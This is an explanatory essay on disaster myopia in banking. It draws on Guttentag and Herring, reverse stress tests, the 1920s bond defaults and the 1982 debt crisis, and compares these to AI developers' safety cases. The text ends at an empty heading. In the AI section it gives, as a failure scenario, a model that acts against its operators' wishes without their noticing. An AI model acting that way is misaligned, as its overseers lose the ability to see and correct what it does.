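# Disaster myopia and why firms dismiss their own failure scenarios

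## What is disaster myopia, and who asks firms to imagine their own failure?

Disaster myopia is a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare, very damaging shocks. In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986), the finance professors Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring used the idea to explain why large banks had lent so much to a few foreign countries that a single default could have crippled them.

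Disaster myopia bears on why firms find a danger and then set it aside. A supervisor asks a bank to work out how it could fail, and the bank's own staff find a way, sometimes in detail. The bank then writes that this will not happen and carries on as before. Something close to this happened before the global financial crisis. In May 2009, while the crisis was still under way, the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, reviewed how banks had been running their stress tests. *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) describes risk managers at many banks who struggled to win senior managers' support for more severe scenarios. Boards and senior managers often regarded extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible. The scenarios that banks called "severe" typically produced losses no larger than three months' earnings.

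Companies that build the most powerful AI models now face a version of the same question, about catastrophes that their models might cause.

### Risk, uncertainty and shocks

Guttentag and Herring start from a distinction that they take from the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight. Every possible event has some probability *p*. Under pure risk, we know *p* with complete confidence, whether it is large or small. Under pure uncertainty, we know nothing about *p* at all. Most events lie somewhere in between: we have some evidence, we make an estimate, and the more we trust the estimate the closer we are to pure risk. (Finance textbooks often use "risk" for the spread of possible outcomes around the expected one, which is a different idea.)

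The probability of a rare event can sometimes be estimated well. Suppose a river floods a plain once every twenty-five years on average, and the land and climate change little. A record covering three centuries would include about a dozen floods, enough for a good estimate of the chance of one in any year. Nobody can say whether the river will flood next year, but an insurer can put the chance at about 4 percent and set a premium.

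We know that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads because we understand how a coin toss works, so we don't need a record of past tosses.

The probability of an economic shock is hard to estimate because decades can pass between shocks, and their causes change in the meantime. By the 1970s, the last wave of defaults by countries was four decades old and governments had created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), so bankers could easily decide that the 1930s were no longer a useful guide. We also don't understand an economy well enough to work out the odds, as we can with a coin toss. Guttentag and Herring therefore place economic shocks much nearer to uncertainty than to risk. A firm can reduce that uncertainty by paying for information and analysis, and Guttentag and Herring regard doing so as the central purpose of risk analysis in most financial institutions.

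As a result, experience corrects mistakes very slowly. A bank that ignores a rare shock altogether may survive for decades without the quick losses from which a gambler learns that he has misjudged a coin.

Guttentag and Herring use "shock" to mean a very rare event that can do severe damage, such as a default by a whole class of borrowers or a run by depositors. Their term "insolvency exposure" means how much of a firm's net worth (what it owns less what it owes) a given shock would destroy. A firm can measure its exposure to a shock fairly well while having little idea how probable the shock is. Disaster myopia is an error about that probability. Guttentag and Herring trace it to two mental shortcuts, one to do with memory and one with attention.

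Both authors taught at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Guttentag had been chief of domestic research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York before he moved there in 1962, according to Wharton's *Jack M. Guttentag*, a 2024 obituary. Herring joined the school in 1972, and his faculty profile, Wharton's *Richard J. Herring*, gives his field as international banking. The debt crisis of August 1982 prompted their essay. Sims and Romero, in *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*, describe how Mexico's finance minister told American officials and the head of the IMF that Mexico could no longer service its $80 billion debt. Fifteen other Latin American countries eventually rescheduled their debts too. The two professors had already argued in June 1981, in a published debate with a Citibank executive, that a global debt crisis was looming.

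### Stress tests, forwards and backwards

A stress test estimates how a chosen bad scenario would affect a firm. The usual description of that scenario, given by the Basel Committee, is "severe but plausible".

A hypothetical bank on a holiday coast has lent €600 million to households and €400 million to hotels, and its net worth is €80 million. For an ordinary stress test, someone picks a recession in which the bank loses 1 percent of its household lending and 6 percent of its hotel lending. These losses of €6 million and €24 million reduce its net worth by three-eighths, to €50 million, so the bank survives.

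A reverse stress test starts from the firm's failure and works back to the scenarios that could cause it. The staff ask what would wipe out the whole €80 million, and find that losing a fifth of the hotel loans would. An oil spill that closed the beaches for two summers running might make that many hotels default at once. The chain of events from the spill to the empty hotels to the bank's ruin is a failure scenario, which means a described path that ends in the firm's collapse or in a catastrophe that the firm causes. The recession test would not have revealed this scenario, because nobody had thought to include an oil spill.

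Guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the United Kingdom's bank supervisor, places failure at the point where the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business. The PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015) notes that a firm may reach that point well before its money runs out. If the coastal bank's large depositors lost confidence after a loss of €50 million, the bank would fail with €30 million still on its books.

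Financial supervisors require many firms to run reverse stress tests. In Britain, the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) requires banks to test their business plans "to failure". The Reserve Bank of New Zealand ran a reverse stress test for its banks in 2024. The European Central Bank (ECB) ran one for 110 banks in 2026, according to its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026).

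These exercises start from different outcomes. The British rule starts from a business plan that no longer works. The ECB instead started from a heavy loss, a fall of three percentage points in each bank's main capital ratio, which it chose to resemble past crises. It then asked each bank to design the geopolitical scenario that would matter most for that bank, which need not be the most likely one.

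### Deciding whether a scenario is plausible

Once a bank has a failure scenario, it has to make a plausibility judgement, deciding whether the scenario is likely enough to act on. Under the British rule, the bank must assess how likely the adverse events are and take measures if the risk of failure is unacceptably high, but the PRA sets the firm's own "risk appetite or tolerance" as the standard. The bank therefore both estimates the probability and sets the threshold, and its senior management or governing body approves the result at least once a year.

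For the coastal bank, a great deal hangs on the number. If the chance of a ruinous spill is 1 in 50 in any year, the expected loss is €1.6 million a year, and the board ought to think hard about lending less to hotels. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is €80,000 a year and the board may reasonably decide to live with it. (Expected loss understates what failure costs, since a dead bank cannot make the money back in better years, but it gives the scale.)

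Past experience would not settle which number is right. Suppose the coast has gone forty years without such a spill. The probability of this is about 45 percent if the true chance is a constant 1 in 50 each year, and about 96 percent if it is 1 in 1,000. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower number, but a board that wants to believe that number will find nothing in the record to contradict it.

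Supervisors are not much better placed. Guttentag and Herring observe that supervisors find it very hard to challenge a bank that is healthy but exposed to a shock of unknown probability, because reasonable people can easily disagree about the odds.

The record may also contain a near miss, an event that could have caused great harm but did not. For example, a tanker may have run aground and floated free with its cargo intact. One board member may take this as a warning, and another as evidence that tankers survive groundings.

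Even a bank that accepts a scenario as plausible can set it aside by planning a way out that may not work. In the ECB's exercise, 59 percent of banks planned to suspend or cut dividends and 40 percent planned to sell portfolios or other assets. The ECB judged some of the banks' plans overly optimistic for a severe crisis, when many banks might try the same things at once.

### The question for AI developers

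A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A risk report is such a developer's published assessment of how much danger its models pose. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for use by a company's own engineers, for example, does not show that the model is safe to release to the public.

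Whether a law or the company's own policy prompts them, a developer's staff can't write either document seriously without asking how one of their models could contribute to a catastrophe, which is similar to the question in a reverse stress test. They might describe a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that acts against its operators' wishes without their noticing. These are failure scenarios in the same sense as the oil spill, and deciding that one is too unlikely to act on is a plausibility judgement.

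The parallel is loose in places. A reverse stress test assumes failure and is used to work out how it could happen, while a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe and gathers support for it, although a good one also addresses how the claim could be false. The bigger difference is who bears the loss. The coastal bank's scenario ends with the bank's ruin, while an AI developer's scenario may end with harm to a great many people unconnected to the company, and the company's net worth is a poor measure of that harm. Banking has a milder version of this problem. Guttentag and Herring note that banks consider what failure would do to their stockholders and managers, but not what it would do to other banks or to confidence in the financial system.

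AI catastrophes are also near the uncertain end of the scale. There is no long record of them to count from, as there is for floods, and nobody understands how large models work well enough to derive a probability, as they can for a coin toss. Developers also keep replacing their models, so evidence about one may not carry over to the next.

### Misjudgement or self-interest?

A firm might find a path to disaster and then dismiss it for either of two reasons. It may misjudge the probability, in which case the people at the coastal bank sincerely believe that the spill will not happen. Or they may have the odds about right but gain by ignoring them, because the bonuses for hotel lending arrive this year and the spill, if it ever comes, will probably come after they have changed jobs.

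Disaster myopia refers only to misjudgement. Guttentag and Herring say that managers' personal interests or the expectation of a government rescue can also lead a firm into excessive exposure, even when everyone sees the probabilities without bias. (This is hard to reconcile with their opening definition, which calls exposure "excessive" when a firm has based its policies on underestimated probabilities. Their later, broader usage is more helpful.) Better information might correct a bank that has misjudged the odds, but it would do little for a bank whose managers already know the odds and are paid to ignore them.

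The two are difficult to tell apart. Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can demonstrate excessive exposure to a shock of unknown probability, even after the shock has happened. A spill next summer would not prove that 1 in 1,000 was the wrong estimate, since unlikely events sometimes happen. They instead draw a comparison with medicine, where people recognized many diseases by their symptoms long before a definitive test could identify the cause. The symptom they propose is a firm's lack of information about its own exposures, which suggests that nobody there has thought about the probability of a shock.

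That symptom is less useful for a firm that has completed a reverse stress test, because the firm has already looked at how it could fail and written down what it found. If it still does nothing, simple inattention is a weaker explanation than it was for the banks of the 1970s, but misjudgement and self-interest both remain possible.

The two can also reinforce each other. Guttentag and Herring argue that pay that rewards short-term results discourages managers from investing in information about rare shocks. A loan officer at the coastal bank whose bonus depends on this year's hotel lending has no reason to ask for a study of tanker traffic. If nobody asks for the study, the board can sincerely call the spill unlikely.

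## Why do firms come to ignore disasters, and why does competition not correct them?

Guttentag and Herring argue that as years pass without a shock, people recall the last one less easily and judge another less likely. When their estimate falls low enough, they treat it as zero. Firms then increase their exposure to a shock and set aside less money to absorb the losses. The essay builds on their 1984 paper, *Credit Rationing and Financial Disorder*, which applied the same reasoning to the whole financial system and concluded that long periods without a major shock leave it more vulnerable.

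Each step can seem reasonable to the people who take it, and a lender who holds back may lose business to one who doesn't.

### How much should thirty quiet years teach?

The availability heuristic means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, because people usually recall frequent events more easily than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency affects memory, and the time since an event last happened is one such influence. By the 1970s, most of the bankers who remembered the country defaults of the 1930s had left the scene. Their successors had only ever seen foreign governments pay. (Banks also seem to lean too heavily on the present in their routine forecasts: Bhojraj, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfect Expectations in Loan Loss Forecasts*, found that these overreact to current conditions.)

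Some of the fall in the estimate is justified, because a quiet year is evidence that shocks are rare. A small model shows how far the estimate should fall.

Suppose a bank does not know λ, the average number of shocks per year. It starts with a gamma distribution for λ, with shape 1 and rate 20 years. The bank therefore considers every possible value of λ but treats lower values as more likely, and its average estimate is 1/20, or 5 percent a year. It starts out roughly as well informed as if it had watched for 20 years and seen one shock.

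Under Bayes' rule, the bank multiplies its belief in each value of λ by the probability that this value would have produced the record so far. Its starting belief is proportional to e^(−20λ), and the probability of *t* years without a shock is e^(−λ*t*). The product is proportional to e^(−(20+*t*)λ), which is another gamma distribution of shape 1, now with a rate of 20 + *t* years. Its average gives the new estimate:

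estimate after *t* quiet years = 1 / (20 + *t*)

The table shows this estimate over eighty years without a shock. It also shows what happens if the bank treats any chance of 2 percent or less as zero, and how often a period that long would pass without a shock if the true chance were 4 percent every year.

| Quiet years | Bayesian estimate | Estimate with a 2% threshold | Chance of so long a calm if the true yearly chance is 4% |
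|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | – |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 66% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 44% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 0% | 29% |
| 80 | 1.0% | 0% | 4% |

After thirty years without a disaster, the Bayesian bank puts the annual chance of one at 2 percent, half the true figure, even though its reasoning is sound. With a true chance of 4 percent, a calm that long happens about 29 percent of the time.

The bank's estimate of 2 percent is too low because of unlucky evidence, not bias. If the true chance had been 1 percent, the same estimate would have been too high. The bank's estimates are correct on average across all the values of λ it originally thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Disaster myopia is a systematic error, so it requires something that pushes the estimate below what the evidence supports.

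Forgetting is one possible explanation. If thirty years without a flood followed the three centuries of river records, the flood insurer's estimate would fall only from 4 percent to 3.6 percent, because a flood two centuries ago counts as much as a recent one. The estimate of someone who relies on memory can fall much further as they forget the old floods.

A lender can also deliberately discard the old record because it thinks the world has changed, as bankers could after the IMF was created. If such a change really makes the old record irrelevant, the lender again knows very little, and a few quiet decades will greatly lower its estimate of the risk of disaster.

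But changes in the world may also make it more dangerous. During the 1970s, banks increasingly protected themselves from rising interest rates by adjusting the interest on their foreign loans to market rates every three to six months. When market rates rose, borrowers had to pay more, and some defaulted. The banks had reduced their interest-rate risk but increased their risk of default. Anyone who cited the new arrangements as a reason to disregard the 1930s should also have considered this added risk.

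### From a small chance to none

Under the threshold heuristic, people treat a probability as zero once it falls below some low level. Guttentag and Herring present it as an unspoken rule for rationing managers' attention, which is scarce in any large firm. Managers can't prepare for everything, so they ignore the least likely dangers. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon's work on how people actually make decisions, and Guttentag and Herring cite a field survey of households' insurance choices to support it.

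In the worked example, the bank's estimate of the annual probability of disaster falls gradually for three decades and then drops from 2 percent to zero, even though the thirtieth quiet year was no more informative than the twenty-ninth. With €80 million at stake, the expected loss drops from €1.6 million a year to zero, so the bank no longer has any reason to hold money back or to pay somebody to study the danger.

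Guttentag and Herring write in a footnote that when shocks are very far apart, a Bayesian ends up behaving like someone who relies on the availability heuristic, because the estimated probability declines with time and "at some point reaches zero". The estimate does decline, but 1/(20 + *t*) never reaches zero, and after 980 quiet years it is still 0.1 percent. No finite run of quiet years can bring a Bayesian to zero unless the starting belief had already ruled shocks out, so the drop to zero has to come from the threshold. The footnote is about behavior, and a bank that puts the chance at 0.1 percent may well lend as though it were zero, but it would respond to a warning very differently from a bank that believes the chance is zero.

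### Exposure grows while the cushion shrinks

Once a bank stops counting a danger, lending that would ruin it if the danger materialized looks like ordinary profitable business. Thirty years before its reverse stress test, the hypothetical coastal bank has lent €200 million to hotels and has a net worth of €100 million. An oil spill that wiped out a fifth of its hotel loans would cost it €40 million, or 40 percent of its net worth. Over the next three decades no spill occurs. The bank doubles its hotel lending to €400 million and lets its net worth fall to €80 million by paying generous dividends, though no single decision along the way needed to look reckless. The same spill would now cost €80 million, the bank's entire net worth.

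Normal accounting does little to stop this. Banks set aside reserves for losses that have occurred, are imminent, or recur often enough to predict, such as those on consumer loans. They usually set nothing aside for a rare shock, which will probably not fall within the current accounting period, and tax laws discourage such reserves. The profit a bank reports in a year without a shock therefore includes money it should have set aside to cover one.

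Even a firm that knows about a danger and has written rules against it can come to ignore it. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England defaulted on his debts and ruined the three leading banks of Florence. The Medici bank, founded later in the same city, prohibited lending to sovereigns in the agreements that set up its branches. But it began to make exceptions, and eventually lent heavily to Charles the Bold of Burgundy and Edward IV of England, whose defaults contributed to its decline.

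Experience is especially misleading when lending to sovereigns. Guttentag and Herring point out that most kings took care to repay while their debts were small, often out of new loans, and that their temptation to default grew with the debt. A lender who had watched a king repay for twenty years had learned only how he behaved when he owed little. The Bayesian example assumes that λ stays the same, but here the lending itself was raising it.

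### The foreign bonds of the 1920s

Guttentag and Herring's main historical evidence comes from the bonds that foreign governments sold to American investors after the First World War. Of about 800 issues, only two suffered any interruption in payments before 1930. According to Mintz's *The Default Index* (1951), both were Brazilian state issues, and at first they missed only their payments into sinking funds, the money set aside to retire the bonds. The large wave of defaults came between 1931 and 1934.

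Under half of the foreign bonds issued in the United States from 1920 to 1930 defaulted, far below the 84 percent that Guttentag and Herring say were in some degree of default by 1937. They take their figure from a study by the economist Ilse Mintz, *Deterioration in the Quality of Foreign Bonds Issued in the United States* (1951), but her own totals contradict it. Mintz reports in the introduction that 18 percent of the loans issued in 1920–24 and 50 percent of those issued in 1925–29 went to borrowers who defaulted in the 1930s, so the combined share for 1920–29 must lie between 18 and 50 percent. Her quarterly figures, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes as FRED's *Default Index of Foreign Government Bonds Publicly Offered in United States*, exceed 84 percent in only two of forty-four quarters.

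The pattern holds after the correction. Foreign bonds went from almost no trouble to very widespread default within a few years. Mintz's numbers also show that lending got worse as the calm continued, which supports the theory in a way the single figure of 84 percent could not. A loan from 1920 had more time to be repaid before the Depression than a loan from 1929, which would make the early loans look better than they were. Mintz therefore counted a repaid loan as bad if the borrower later defaulted on anything, and the deterioration was still clear.

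The prices that investors accepted are closer to direct evidence of what they believed. Mintz's *An Interpretation* (1951) compares the extra yield that investors demanded on foreign bonds over safe ones. In 1925 it was 2.18 percentage points, and 30 percent of the bonds eventually failed. In 1928 it was slightly lower, at 2.00 points, but 65 percent failed. Mintz considers the absence of defaults at the time the most important single reason that investors did not demand more. That absence also encouraged more lending, and she adds that new loans were paying off old ones, which let bad debtors postpone the defaults that would have alarmed everyone.

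A fair objection is that these risks are easier to see in hindsight. Most of the Latin American debtors examined in *The Anatomy of Financial Crises* (Eichengreen and Portes, 1987) grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1925 and 1929. Chile grew by almost 11 percent a year, and it defaulted in 1931. Whether the loans were sound depended on whether such growth would last, and Eichengreen and Portes think the answer is "surely more obvious with hindsight". A sensible lender in 1928 could have thought it very unlikely that a depression as severe as the one that followed would occur.

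But the Depression cannot explain why late loans did so much worse than early ones, since it affected both. Bankers also received warnings at the time. In 1927, the president of Peru's reserve bank traveled to New York and told bankers they were lending far too much and should at least halve their loans. They still went ahead with their first loan to Peru afterwards. Mintz finds that bankers often dismissed such warnings as not applying to the loan they were about to make.

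She also finds that the bankers examined budgets, trade figures and past debts, sent experts abroad and consulted foreign banks before lending. One firm justified its Peruvian bonds partly by noting that the government's ordinary revenues had grown by 186 percent between 1913 and 1926. Its mistake was to expect a credit-fueled boom to continue. This evidence fits poorly with Guttentag and Herring's view that a lack of information is the typical symptom of disaster myopia. Their view fits the 1970s better, when banks routinely lent to countries without adequate data on what those countries already owed. The lenders of the 1920s had plenty of information but interpreted it in light of the good years they had just lived through.

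### Why careful lenders lose ground

When shocks are rare, competition can help lenders who misjudge the odds grow at the expense of those who judge them well. Economists usually expect competition to correct widespread error, because lenders who misjudge the odds lose money and shrink, lenders who judge them well prosper, and prices come to reflect the better judgement. This works when losses arrive often enough to separate good lenders from bad.

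Suppose two banks each face a 4 percent chance every year of a shock that destroys 30 percent of their loans. The expected loss is 0.04 × 30 percent, or 1.2 percent of the loans a year. A bank that accounts for the shock must charge 1.2 percentage points more than a rival that ignores it, just to cover this loss. Borrowers get the same money from either bank, so most choose the cheaper one.

If the shock has a 4 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that the rival gets through ten years without it is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66 percent. In about two cases out of three, the reckless bank therefore wins customers for a decade while the careful bank has to explain to shareholders why it charges for a risk that hasn't materialized. The careful bank can match the rival's price and take the same risk without being compensated for it, or keep its price and lose the business.

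Even if the careful bank kept every customer, it would need twenty-five years without a disaster to build a reserve that covers the possible loss of €300 million. Its extra charge brings in €12 million a year, so after ten years it would have collected €120 million. These figures leave out any interest earned on the reserve.

New lenders make the problem worse. When existing banks set nothing aside for a shock, their returns can look unusually high, and outsiders who also ignore the shock will want to enter the market. Between 1973 and 1980, an average of sixty-six financial institutions a year made large international loans for the first time. In a survey of banks by the Group of 30, an international body of financiers and economists, 70 percent of respondents rated aggressive pricing by newcomers as a very important source of pressure on lending margins.

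Banks can hide the effect of thinner margins for a time by holding less capital. A bank that earns a margin of 1 percent on its loans and holds capital equal to 8 percent of them makes a return of 12.5 percent on that capital. If competition cuts the margin to 0.75 percent, the bank can still report 12.5 percent by letting its capital fall to 6 percent of its loans. Once most banks have done this, 6 percent looks normal, and a bank that stays at 8 percent has to explain its poor returns. When margins fall again, banks reduce their capital further to keep up their returns.

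Investors who see the danger could in principle bet against the lenders or their borrowers, but this is hard in some of the markets that suffer most. Herring points out in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, that nobody could easily bet on a fall in commercial property because there was no organized market for such bets. A pessimist can decline to lend against an office block, but that does not lower its price while optimists are still lending.

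The foreign bonds allow a rough test of the competition argument. In *Quality of Foreign Loans Initiated by Individual Banking Houses* (1951), Mintz traced about $5 billion of bonds, excluding Canadian ones, to the eleven New York houses that arranged them. The two houses with the best records arranged 52 percent of the total in 1920–24, but only 33 percent in 1925–30. The share arranged by the six with the worst records rose from 14 percent to 39 percent. A Commerce Department specialist later told the Senate that some twenty-nine representatives of American financial houses had been in Colombia at the same time, competing for loans.

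Mintz separates the effect of this shift from the effect of each house's own declining standards. The share of bonds that went bad rose from 17 percent in the early period to 60 percent in the late period. If every house had kept its original share of the business, declining standards alone would have raised it to 41 percent. The remaining 19 percentage points of the increase came from business moving to less careful or less competent houses.

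This is good evidence that competition can spread carelessness, but it does not establish the essay's stronger suggestion that competition may drive prudent institutions out of the market. The two best houses arranged almost as many dollars of bonds in the late period as in the early one, and lost share because the other nine more than doubled their combined business. The houses also arranged bonds for the public to buy and did not have to keep any. A bad bond damaged a house's reputation, whereas a bad loan directly reduces a bank's net worth. The 1970s suggest that banks were still not careful enough, even though they kept their loans.

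### Planning to leave early

A bank's senior managers need more than the optimism of loan officers, whose pay and prospects depend on this year's lending, to believe that heavy exposure is safe. Guttentag and Herring think that many found a reason in what they call a policy of revocable commitments, which means taking positions that the firm believes it can reverse quickly if danger appears. In foreign lending, this mainly meant making short-term loans. Citibank wrote in its annual report for 1981 that shorter maturities reduced country risk because they let the bank adjust its exposure as conditions changed.

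A bank that believes this has little reason to study the odds of a shock several years away, because it only needs to see trouble coming a few months ahead.

But every other lender has the same plan. A country might owe ten banks $1 billion each, all due within six months, and hold $2 billion in foreign currency. Each bank can look at its own loan and correctly conclude that the country could repay it, but the country can repay only two of the ten. If one well-informed bank starts to withdraw, the others will take this as a sign of danger and try to withdraw too. The country will then stop paying, and the six-month loans will become loans of indefinite length.

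Guttentag and Herring call this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true for one lender is true for all of them together. The plan may work for a bank that is better informed and quicker than its rivals, but when all the banks rely on it, it fails in the situation they adopted it for. By then it has also encouraged them to lend more.

A large exposure can even make a bank lend more when trouble arrives, which Guttentag and Herring compare to quicksand. Suppose a bank caps its loans to a country at 30 percent of its capital, reaches that cap, and learns that the country will default next month without another loan. An almost certain loss of 30 percent now is more worrying than a possible loss of 35 percent later, so the bank may willingly exceed its own cap.

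### Safety in numbers

The expectation of a government rescue can tempt even a bank that judges the odds of disaster correctly to take the risk. It also contributes to disaster myopia, because a bank that expects others to absorb its worst losses has less reason to find out how likely those losses are.

The chance of a rescue depends on how many banks are in trouble together. A government can let one bank fail for lending too much to Mexico, but if nine of the largest banks have done the same, it faces a possible collapse of the banking system. A bank therefore has reason to keep its capital and its lending to each country roughly in line with those of its rivals, which Guttentag and Herring call herding. A bank that stays out gives up years of profitable business to avoid a disaster that governments might have protected it from anyway.

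Herding can also be less calculated. Herring suggests in the Knowledge at Wharton article that people who lack a firm basis for a decision take comfort from seeing others decide the same way. Supervisors sometimes encourage this by giving banks comparisons with their peers. When every bank's estimate depends on the others', banks can all make the same mistake and think they reached the same answer independently.

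The expectation of rescue also weakens another check on banks, their lenders' caution. When Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks, nearly failed in May 1984, sixty-six other banks had lent it more than their entire capital. Nine days after rumors of its bankruptcy began, the American authorities guaranteed all of its creditors. Its managers and shareholders lost heavily, so the episode gave bank managers little reason to feel safe, but creditors could conclude that the authorities would protect them. Creditors who expect to get their money back have little reason to charge a risky bank higher interest.

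In *Politics, International Banking, and the Debt Crisis of 1982*, the historians Altamura and Flores Zendejas find from archival records that banks' lending before the crisis was driven largely by competition, their home governments' preferences, and the assumption that governments and international organizations would provide support if things went wrong. This confirms several of the conditions that Guttentag and Herring list. It also gives misjudgement a smaller role than Guttentag and Herring's title suggests, because a banker who lends at his government's wish and expects its help may know how risky the borrower is.

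The results were visible by December 1982, four months after the debt crisis broke out. The nine largest American international banks had combined capital of $29 billion. Their loans to Brazil averaged 48.8 percent of capital (about $14 billion), and their loans to Mexico averaged 45.2 percent (about $13 billion). Complete default by both would have destroyed almost all of that capital, even on a generous definition that included some long-term debt and the provisions already made for bad loans. At eight of the ten largest American banks, disclosed loans to five troubled countries together exceeded shareholders' equity, and at three of those banks they were more than double it.

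American law limited how much a national bank could lend to any one borrower, then usually to 10 percent of the bank's capital, but it did not apply the limit to a country as a whole. A Brazilian utility and a Brazilian steelmaker counted as separate borrowers if each had its own means of repayment. Yet both needed dollars to service their loans, and if Brazil ran short of dollars, they would stop paying at the same time.

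Banks' internal limits were not much help either. In early 1982, a large Japanese bank showed Guttentag and Herring its lending quotas, the five largest of which were for the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. Its five largest actual exposures were to Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada. Except for Canada, the countries with the largest quotas were not the ones that most wanted to borrow.

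High exposure does not prove that a bank misjudged the danger. The same nine American banks had even more at stake in Japan, at 73.3 percent of capital, and nobody accused them of recklessness there. As evidence of what lenders believed, Guttentag and Herring cite a study by the economist Sebastian Edwards, who estimated the probability of default implied by interest margins on loans to five Latin American countries. Between 1976 and 1980, the implied probability rose significantly only for Venezuela. It barely rose for Brazil and fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay. All five had trouble paying their debts in the 1980s. This pattern fits disaster myopia, but competition and hopes of a rescue would also push margins down, so margins alone cannot show that lenders felt safer.

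### Why warnings fail to register

Mounting signs of trouble can stop this process only if a bank still thinks a default is possible. Suppose a bank puts the chance at 2 percent, then notices something ten times as likely before a default as at other times, such as wealthy residents moving their savings abroad. Odds of 1 to 49 become 10 to 49, and the estimate rises from 2 percent to 17 percent. If the bank had set the chance at zero, multiplying by ten would leave it at zero. Few bankers do this calculation literally, but once managers stop considering a danger, nobody is assigned to watch for it, and the effect is much the same.

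Guttentag and Herring add that bankers have a motive to ignore danger. They use the psychological term "cognitive dissonance" for how people protect their self-esteem when new information suggests that an earlier decision was unwise. A banker with half his capital in two countries can ignore bad news about them, reject it, or accept it and change some other belief so that the decision still seems right. For instance, he might accept that Mexico is short of dollars but decide that higher oil prices will soon fix this. Admitting the mistake hurts more when the exposure is larger, so the banks with the most to lose may be the slowest to react.

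By May 1980, Guttentag and Herring were arguing that a wave of defaults had become more likely, but lending sped up. An IMF report found that in all of the developing countries without oil that rescheduled their bank debts between 1978 and the third quarter of 1983, bank loans had first grown very rapidly. Some of the money came from credit lines that the banks had already promised, but much of it was new short-term lending just before the crisis. Part of it paid for capital flight, as residents who had lost confidence in their governments sent their savings abroad. The large international banks should have noticed this, because many of those savings were being deposited with them.

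Guttentag and Herring find this hard to explain without cognitive dissonance, but their own account also suggests that a bank already heavily exposed to a struggling borrower may knowingly lend more to prevent a default. They also caution that a banker who clings to an old decision did not necessarily make it badly, since well-founded decisions can turn out badly. The best evidence for cognitive dissonance is that the loans financed capital flight, because money that leaves the country straight away does little to help it repay its old loans.

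If warnings have little effect, firms have to learn from the shock itself, and they may learn only a narrow lesson. In *Neglected Risks*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) describe the view that investors fail to see the similarities between one bubble and the next, so each crisis surprises them. Something similar happened after the debt crisis of 1982, which taught banks that countries could default. The biggest American banks were also relying heavily on short-term money that their lenders could withdraw within days, and by 1984 they had reduced this dependence by less than a tenth. Regulators began to require extra capital against foreign lending only after the crisis, and mostly for loans to countries already in trouble.

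## What do managers gain by dismissing a failure they have found?

Managers can profit from a danger that will probably cost their firm money, because they are paid every year and the loss may come after they have left. The rarer the shock and the more often managers change jobs, the less likely they are to be affected by it. A consultant on executive pay told Guttentag and Herring that most large American banks tied bonuses to annual performance. Senior officers' bonuses depended on the whole bank's results, while junior officers' bonuses usually depended on their own department's. Loan officers also changed jobs often, so the one who made a loan would probably have moved on, perhaps to another bank, before the borrower got into trouble.

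Suppose an activity earns a firm €12 million a year but carries a 4 percent chance each year of losing €500 million. The expected loss from that risk is €20 million a year, so the firm loses €8 million a year on average and ought to stop the activity. The manager who runs it earns an extra €100,000 a year from it and plans to stay three years. If the €500 million loss happened in that time, she would lose €1 million in shares, savings and future earnings.

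The chance of at least one shock in three years is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5 percent. Her expected loss is about €115,000 and her extra pay is €300,000, so she expects to gain about €185,000. This assumes she keeps all three years' extra pay even if the shock comes. If the extra pay stopped with the shock, she would still expect to gain about €161,000. She therefore has good financial reason to call the danger too remote to act on, even though she has the odds exactly right.

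The firm should stop once the yearly chance of a shock exceeds 2.4 percent (€12 million divided by €500 million), but the manager does better by carrying on until the chance exceeds about 11 percent. Suppose nobody knows whether the true figure is 1 percent or 10 percent, and a study could settle it. The study would be very valuable to the firm but worth nothing to the manager, since she would carry on in either case, and it might persuade her superiors to close the activity down.

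### What would change her answer?

The table varies how long the manager stays and how long her money remains at risk. The firm's expected loss is €8 million a year in every case.

| Arrangement | Manager's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| She stays one year | +€60,000 |
| She stays three years | +€185,000 |
| She stays ten years | +€665,000 |
| She stays three years, and forfeits the extra pay if a shock comes in that time | +€150,000 |
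| She stays three years, and forfeits the extra pay if a shock comes within seven years | +€110,000 |
| She stays three years, and both the extra pay and the €1 million are at risk for seven years | −€23,000 |
| She stays three years, and both are at risk for ten years | −€136,000 |

By itself, a ten-year stay gives the manager even more reason to carry on, because each further year brings another €100,000 and adds at most €40,000 to her expected loss. Job mobility would matter more if the danger grew over time, as it did when banks kept lending to the same countries in the 1970s, because a manager could then collect the early bonuses and leave before the worst years.

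Holding back her extra pay has a modest effect, because it is only €300,000. Her answer changes if the €1 million also stays at risk for several years after she leaves. Rules that defer or reclaim bankers' pay are meant to have this effect.

The other remedy is to make her personal loss bigger. Her extra pay is 1/120 of what the activity earns, and the same share of the firm's €500 million loss would be about €4.2 million. If she stood to lose that much, her expected loss would be about €167,000 a year and she would want to stop the activity. But few managers have €4.2 million for a firm to take.

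The example gives a euro lost the same weight as a euro gained. Many people would turn down the manager's gamble for fear of losing €1 million, and a manager might also care about her colleagues or the firm's customers. Finding out how many bankers were in her position and acted on it requires evidence of what they earned and sold.

### The banker who explained it

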